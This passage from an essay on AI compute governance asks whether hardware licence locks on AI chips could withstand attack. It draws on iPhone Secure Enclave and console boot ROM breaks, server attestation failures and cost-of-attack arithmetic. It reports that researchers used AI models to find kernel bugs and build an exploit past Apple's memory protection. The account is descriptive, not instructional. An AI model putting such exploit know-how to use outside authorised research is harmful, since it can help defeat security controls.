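Up to the A11, the Enclave kept such records in a simple memory chip with no security features. Apple paired the A12 and later chips with a separate storage chip that has its own boot ROM, secret key and sensors for physical tampering. A second version of this storage chip, from autumn 2020, also counts passcode attempts. It adds one to the count before it checks a guess, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting the power after a wrong answer. When the attempts exceed the limit, ten on an iPhone, it erases a secret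 that the phone needs to decrypt the data. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. This counter is the part of the iPhone most similar to the usage meter in an offline licence for AI chips, because it has to keep an accurate count while the device is in an attacker's hands.

Apple put the new storage chip in products with its next processor and also in new products that used the A12 and A13, which were already in production. MacRumors' *Apple Made Sudden Security Changes to its Chips in Fall 2020* (2021) called such a change unusual and interpreted it as a response to GrayKey. The article described Apple's documents as unclear about whether newly made units of older models, such as the iPhone 11, also had the new chip. Phones that Apple had already sold kept the weaker version.

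The Enclave's boot ROM could also contain a flaw that Apple can't patch. Since the A13, Apple's chips have included a separate piece of hardware, the Boot Monitor, to limit the damage from such a flaw. Before newly loaded code can run, the Boot Monitor resets the Enclave's processor and computes a fingerprint of the code. The keys that protect the owner's data depend partly on this fingerprint. If an attacker tricks the boot ROM into accepting an altered operating system for the Enclave, the altered system has a different fingerprint and gets different keys, which don't decrypt the data. This is stronger than a second signature check, because an attacker could use a glitch to get past a check, but skipping a step doesn't produce the right keys.

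### Where the Enclave has failed

The first well-known failure, a minor one, came in August 2017, when a hacker called xerub published the key that decrypts the Enclave's firmware on the iPhone 5s. Like the leaked PlayStation 5 keys, it let people read the code but not alter it, and it didn't expose anyone's data.

In July 2020, a member of the Chinese hacking team Pangu reported a more serious, unpatchable flaw in the Secure Enclave boot ROMs of older chips. To use it, an attacker needed control of the main processor, which checkm8 already provided on the same chips.

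Apple was then trying to use the Enclave to contain checkm8, because it couldn't repair SecureROM but could update the Enclave's software. Katalov (2022), in *iOS 16*, describes two attempts. In iOS 14 Apple made the Enclave on the A10 and A11 withhold the owner's data after a checkm8 attack if the phone had a passcode. Researchers then found an Enclave flaw on the A10, probably the one from Pangu, and used it to get round the block, but they found none on the A11. In iOS 16 Apple tightened the rule so that the A11 Enclave withheld the data if the owner had ever set a passcode.

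The A11 is probably the best evidence that the Enclave deserves its reputation, because the Enclave kept protecting data on phones whose main boot ROM anyone could break. But the Enclave did not restore Apple's control over the software, since an owner who wiped an A11 phone and then never set a passcode could still jailbreak it.

The Enclave has also failed to stop people from guessing passcodes, which is its main purpose. GrayKey, which police forces have been able to buy since 2018, relied on exploits that allowed unlimited guesses. Elcomsoft sells a tool that recovers the passcode on A8 devices such as the iPhone 6, which have an Enclave but not the later storage chip. Makers of such tools rarely publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell exactly which iPhones the tools can open at any given time.

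The usbliter8 research shows no compromise of the Enclave. 9to5Mac reports that passcodes and encrypted data remain secure, though Paradigm Shift warns that control of the main processor opens more ways to attack the Enclave. The Enclave is now the main remaining barrier on A12 phones, as it was on A10 and A11 phones after checkm8. A12 phones have a better storage chip than those earlier phones but no Boot Monitor. Pangu's announcement came about ten months after checkm8, while usbliter8 had been public for less than six months by early December 2026.

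### Memory Integrity Enforcement and the Mac exploit

Boot ROM attacks need physical access. Spyware makers usually want to break into a phone remotely, and they mostly do so by exploiting memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In September 2025 Apple introduced a defence against these errors, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), in the iPhone 17's A19 chip, and later added it to the M5 chip for Macs and iPads.

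MIE gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the right tag to use the block. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so a write that runs past the end of its block fails. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, which stops a program from reaching it through an outdated reference. The tags are only four bits long, so an attacker who guesses at random is right about one time in sixteen. A wrong guess immediately crashes the program, and the attacker must start again.

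Apple spent five years on MIE and had its own attack team test it throughout. The team tried to rebuild real spyware exploit chains from recent years and could not get any of them to work, even after substituting new bugs. Apple did say that MIE misses some memory errors, such as a write that stays inside its own block of memory, and that no security is perfect. Elcomsoft's experience supports Apple's account. Afonin reports that the company's data-extraction exploit works on older iPhones with iOS 26.0, but that on an iPhone 17 MIE shuts down the extraction program as soon as it tries the exploit.

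In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a Mac with MIE. Bruce Dang found two bugs on 25 April, and he and his colleagues Dion Blazakis and Josh Maine had a working exploit by 1 May. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* puts the time from discovery to finished exploit at about five days. They used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview both to find the bugs and to develop the exploit. According to Calif, the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past MIE still needed human expertise.

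Calif published details of the bugs on 27 July and invited others to build their own exploits. *Calif MIE, Part I* describes one attempt, in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 worked for five days and was able to read and write kernel memory but did not get full control of the system.

Calif's exploit let an ordinary user who could already run programs on an M5 Mac become root, the account with the highest privileges, on macOS 26.4.1. The exploit showed that MIE doesn't stop every memory attack on the kernel, but it did not break the boot ROM, the chain of trust or the Secure Enclave, and Calif demonstrated nothing on an iPhone. Mac owners can already become root with their own password, so the exploit gave them little access that Apple withholds. Apple fixed both bugs in macOS 26.6, about three months after Calif found them.

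## How far the record carries over to AI chips

Security that eventually fails may still be good enough for an AI chip if it lasts until the chip is no longer useful. The table shows when the console and iPhone breaks happened, in years since launch. The last column counts only breaks that the maker could not patch in devices already sold, because a regulator could require users of licensed chips to install patches. For iPhones, the table covers only attacks on the boot ROM.

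| Device | Launch | Years to first public break | Years to first unpatchable break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | About 1 at most | 5 to 6 (main processor) |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 | 4 |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 10 to 11 | 12 |
| Switch | 2017 | About 1 | About 1 |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | About 2 | None known after 6 |
| Xbox Series X and S | 2020 | 3 to 4 | None known after 6 |
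| Switch 2 | 2025 | 1.3 | None known after 1.5 |
| iPhone, A4 chip | 2010 | Not counted | Less than 1 |
| iPhone, A5 to A11 | 2011 to 2017 | Not counted | 2 to 8 |
| iPhone, A12 and A13 | 2018 and 2019 | Not counted | 7 to 8 |
| iPhone, A14 | 2020 | Not counted | None known after 6 |

Estimates of an AI chip's working life vary because people measure different things. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years, according to *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026). The article covers an analysis by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, who thinks the economic life is closer to three years. By his figures, an Nvidia H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, as newer chips did far more with the same electricity. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives one to three years,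 partly because heavy use wears the hardware out, though Tully reports that the chips can physically run much longer.

Three to six years is a reasonable range, but export controls can lengthen it. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that in June 2026 five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chip tripled in price on the Chinese black market, to as much as $82,000. A chip that an American cloud company would replace may still be worth unlocking in China.

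These figures give some support to the favourable reading. The Xbox One and the A12 and A13 boot ROMs all held for more than six years, and three devices from 2020 have gone six years without a known unpatchable break. Older devices did much worse. The main exception among the newer ones is the Switch, whose flaw was in a boot ROM made by Nvidia.

This comparison makes the record look slightly better than it is, though, because makers sell the same design for years. If a customer buys a chip two years after launch and uses it for six, the design has to stay unbroken for eight years, slightly longer than the A12 did.

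### Secret breaks and larger budgets

The table also records only when the public learned of a break. Magnet Forensics alleges that it had the A12 and A13 exploit before anyone published it. A company or state that unlocked restricted AI chips would have even less reason to disclose the break, because it would want to keep using the chips, whereas a jailbreaker may want recognition. A regulator might notice that some chips had stopped requesting licences, but chips that are broken or in storage also stop requesting them.

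How long a defence lasts also depends on how much effort people put into attacking it. The Xbox One's boot ROM held for twelve years, but the attack that broke it took one researcher about two years. Nobody knows how long it would have held against a hundred engineers with a laboratory.

In April 2024, Rohlf objected to using the Secure Enclave as a precedent. He argues that attackers would spend far more to defeat an export control than to break into an iPhone, so designers should assume they will find any flaw. He therefore wants an attack to be extremely expensive, with a total cost that rises at least in proportion to the number of chips.

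### When an attack pays

Some simple arithmetic shows what Rohlf's condition achieves. Suppose an attacker spends *R* once on research and then *c* on each chip. If the attacker has *N* chips and unlocking each one is worth *V*, the attack pays when

*N* × (*V* − *c*) > *R*

As an illustration, suppose an attacker has 10,000 chips, each worth $30,000 more unlocked than locked. If unlocking costs $1,000 per chip, the attacker gains $29,000 on each and can spend up to $290 million on research without losing money. If it costs $25,000 per chip, that limit falls to $50 million. Above $30,000 per chip, no spending on research is worthwhile, however many chips the attacker has.

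Rohlf gives examples of a low and a high *c*. If every chip's security module had the same memory bug, one program could unlock them all and *c* would be close to zero. If the attacker had to build custom hardware and extract a different key from every chip, *c* could be high.

But attack costs that rise in proportion to the number of chips will deter a buyer of thousands only if designers bring *c* close to *V*. At $1,000 per chip, spending $290 million on research is still worthwhile. The Bliss attack on the Xbox One is similar, since it requires soldering on every console but only a few cheap parts.

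The example sets *V* at $30,000, a bit less than an H100 earned in its second year, on Brightman's figures. Newer chips may be worth far more. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that sellers there offer servers with Nvidia's restricted B300 chip for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so each chip sells for $70,000 to $85,000 in the United States and carries a premium of roughly $350,000 in China.

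If someone could buy locked chips at the American price and sell them unlocked at the Chinese one, *V* would be about $350,000. Even if the attack cost $25,000 per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would then justify spending up to $3.25 billion on research. This is an upper estimate, since $3.4 million is the highest asking price and prices would fall if someone unlocked chips in bulk. It still suggests that an example based on $30,000 may understate the incentive to attack.

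Other ways of getting computing power limit *V*. Nobody would pay $100,000 to unlock a chip if an equally good one without a lock cost less. Rohlf objects to the whole scheme on related grounds, arguing that unless every chip covered by the export controls has the mechanism, an adversary will use the ones that don't.

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly considers a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Its more ambitious case is a state that attacks openly. Spending $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips comes to $100,000 per chip. That would be a bad investment at the values in the first example and a good one at B300 prices, but a government might pay it in either case because it may not care about profit at all.

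### What is different about AI chips

AI chips are expensive enough to carry much better protection than a console. Microsoft's console sold for $499, which is less than 1% of the American price of a B300. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof housing with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The design is supposed to resist even states, but its developers concede that early versions "may need to compromise on security". According to Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it is still unknown how much passing all the chip's data through a second processor would reduce speed. Another survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rates the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium and estimates that they will take one to five years.

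An enclosure that destroys the chip can also make failed attempts expensive. If an attacker ruins one chip for every chip unlocked, *c* includes the price of the ruined chip. In the first example, losing a $30,000 chip would wipe out the profit. Losing a chip would deter a B300 smuggler much less, because a replacement at the American price costs only about a quarter of the premium.

The most powerful AI chips also run in large data centres, which inspectors can visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the security problems of on-chip verification "severe, unsolved", but suggests that monitoring the site, for example with tamper-evident cameras, could counter physical attacks.

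Renewable licences give the defender a third advantage. Petrie uses them because no regulator can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown place. Requiring renewal can also force owners to install security patches, but these protect only chips that nobody has yet unlocked. Once an attacker has disabled the licence check, the chip no longer needs a renewal and its owner can refuse every later patch.

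Attackers of AI chips may be states or state-owned organisations. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the security firm Lava detected 32 B300s by monitoring systems connected to the network of China Telecom, which the Chinese state owns. This doesn't show that anyone tried to alter the chips, which have no licence to remove, but it does suggest who might have a motive to remove one if they did.

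One buyer may also hold thousands of chips. Most console owners had to wait for somebody else to research and publish an attack, then modify their own machines. A company with 10,000 chips could pay for the research itself, lose a few dozen chips to it, and train a small team to modify the rest, all without having to publish anything.

Console makers can at least ban modified machines from online play, which many owners value. A data centre can train a model without contacting the chip's maker, so an owner of unlocked chips loses little by staying offline.

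AI chips would probably get less free testing too, because few hobbyists can spend $70,000 on a chip. Many people can afford a games console to experiment on, and their published attacks helped Microsoft design the next model. The prize that CNAS proposed for finding flaws would replace some of this testing. Research may also be getting easier for everyone, since Calif's team used an AI model to help get past Apple's newest memory protection in days.

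### The attestation of server chips

The hardware closest to AI chips has a worse recent record than the iPhone. In October 2025 researchers announced that they had defeated the remote attestation of current server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that their equipment cost less than $1,000 and that hobbyists could buy it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. That overestimate is a reason for caution when estimating *R* or *c* for an AI chip.

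The attack needs physical access to the server, but it worked on fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which is meant to keep a customer's code and data secret from whoever operates the machine. Chuang and colleagues could run AI software without these protections and still pass Nvidia's attestation check.

Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they expect the data centre to provide physical security. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, had already co-written a RAND report with a similar warning about AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the report as saying that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Engineers designed those features to separate customers who share a cloud machine, but an operating licence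 would have to restrain the company that owns the machine.

A reasonable reply is that these attacks work because of a lack of demand for high security. The essay *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* makes this argument about trusted execution environments, the protected areas inside a processor that the attacks target. The technology to stop some of the attacks has long existed, and Intel once used part of it but removed it because it slowed the processor. Chuang and colleagues describe the same change, which helped Intel expand the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

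So the failures do not show that secure hardware is impossible. But AI chips depend on fast access to large amounts of memory, and their makers would feel the same pressure to trade security for speed. A law requiring the protection could counter that pressure, although somebody would have to test whether the makers had complied.

Some users of the affected processors have responded by trusting a machine only after checking that it is in a secure cloud data centre. This is sensible for them, but it doesn't help much with a smuggled chip, because the chip's owner controls the building it is in.

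### Making tampering evident

Ansari argues that governments should ask which attacker a chip has to resist, rather than treat "tamper-proof" as something a chip either is or isn't. A company trying to avoid licence fees will mostly look for mistakes in software, which existing techniques can largely address. A well-funded group outside government can also attack some chips physically. A state with a semiconductor laboratory can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible, even for a very capable state.

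Ansari would therefore settle for evidence of tampering by states. The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether countries have diverted nuclear material. They can't physically stop a government from diverting it, but a government that expects to be caught may not try.

Inspections also make an attack less profitable. If *p* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is what the attacker then loses, the attack pays only when *N* × (*V* − *c*) is greater than *R* + *pF*. Suppose unlocking 10,000 chips would bring in $50 million before research costs, and a company has a 50% chance of getting caught and losing access to $200 million worth of future chips. The expected loss from getting caught is $100 million, so the attack isn't worth it even if the research is free.

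This works for what CNAS calls a covertly adversarial setting, in which the owner needs to avoid detection. For a smuggler whom no inspector can reach, *p* is close to zero. A state that has openly left an agreement has little more to lose from discovery. In both cases tamper-evidence adds almost nothing, and the chip needs enough physical resistance to keep *c* high. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls robust anti-tamper techniques essential against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

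Ansari's argument about scale also has a weakness, because the expense of the most sophisticated attacks is reassuring only if the designers have removed the cheap ones. A state that can afford to alter circuits one chip at a time would still prefer a software bug that works on all of them, and the boot ROM attacks on the Switch and the iPhone needed no laboratory. At a premium of $350,000 per chip, the state could also afford a lot of laboratory work on each one.

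Ansari worries more about a state that inserts a back door while the chips are being designed or made, because one change could affect an entire production run. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of the finished chips. Parties to a treaty would also need such checks to confirm that a rival's chips contained no hidden functions. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using trusted hardware to monitor AI.

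### Thousands of locks on one chip

Consoles and iPhones concentrate their security in a few places, so an attacker who gets past the boot ROM usually controls much of the device. Petrie's September 2025 proposal spreads security across an AI chip in thousands of small blocks. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as routing data in one of two directions.

When the chip powers up, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each authorised operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip produces faulty results. To bypass the licensing, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks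 without damaging the circuits around them.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. In the main design, the blocks contain only a public key, so they hold no secret for the owner to steal. This avoids the problem that defeated server attestation.

The design should resist glitches very well. The Bliss attack needed two glitches in the same start-up, which was already hard. An attack that needed thousands would be hopeless if the blocks failed independently. But if the blocks all shared a design mistake, the same trick might work on every block in every chip. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

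Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors leaves little room for glitch detectors and other protections, and that the blocks sit exposed across the chip with no enclosure. The first problem seems manageable, since blocks three times as large would still take up only about 1.5% of an H100. The second is harder to judge without a prototype to attack. Petrie lists secure enclosures as a possible extra layer, so the blocks could be combined with one.

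Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue valid licences for every chip, however many blocks each chip had, much as anyone could sign PlayStation 3 software after Sony's key became public. Petrie would require several parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and would use different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key.

Neither blocks nor enclosures can protect chips that are already in use. Ansari, citing CNAS, allows 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips have the new hardware. The total is five and a half to eight years, about as long as the A12's boot ROM lasted. Meanwhile, buyers could keep using older chips without a lock, and the price of five-year-old A100 servers suggests that many would.
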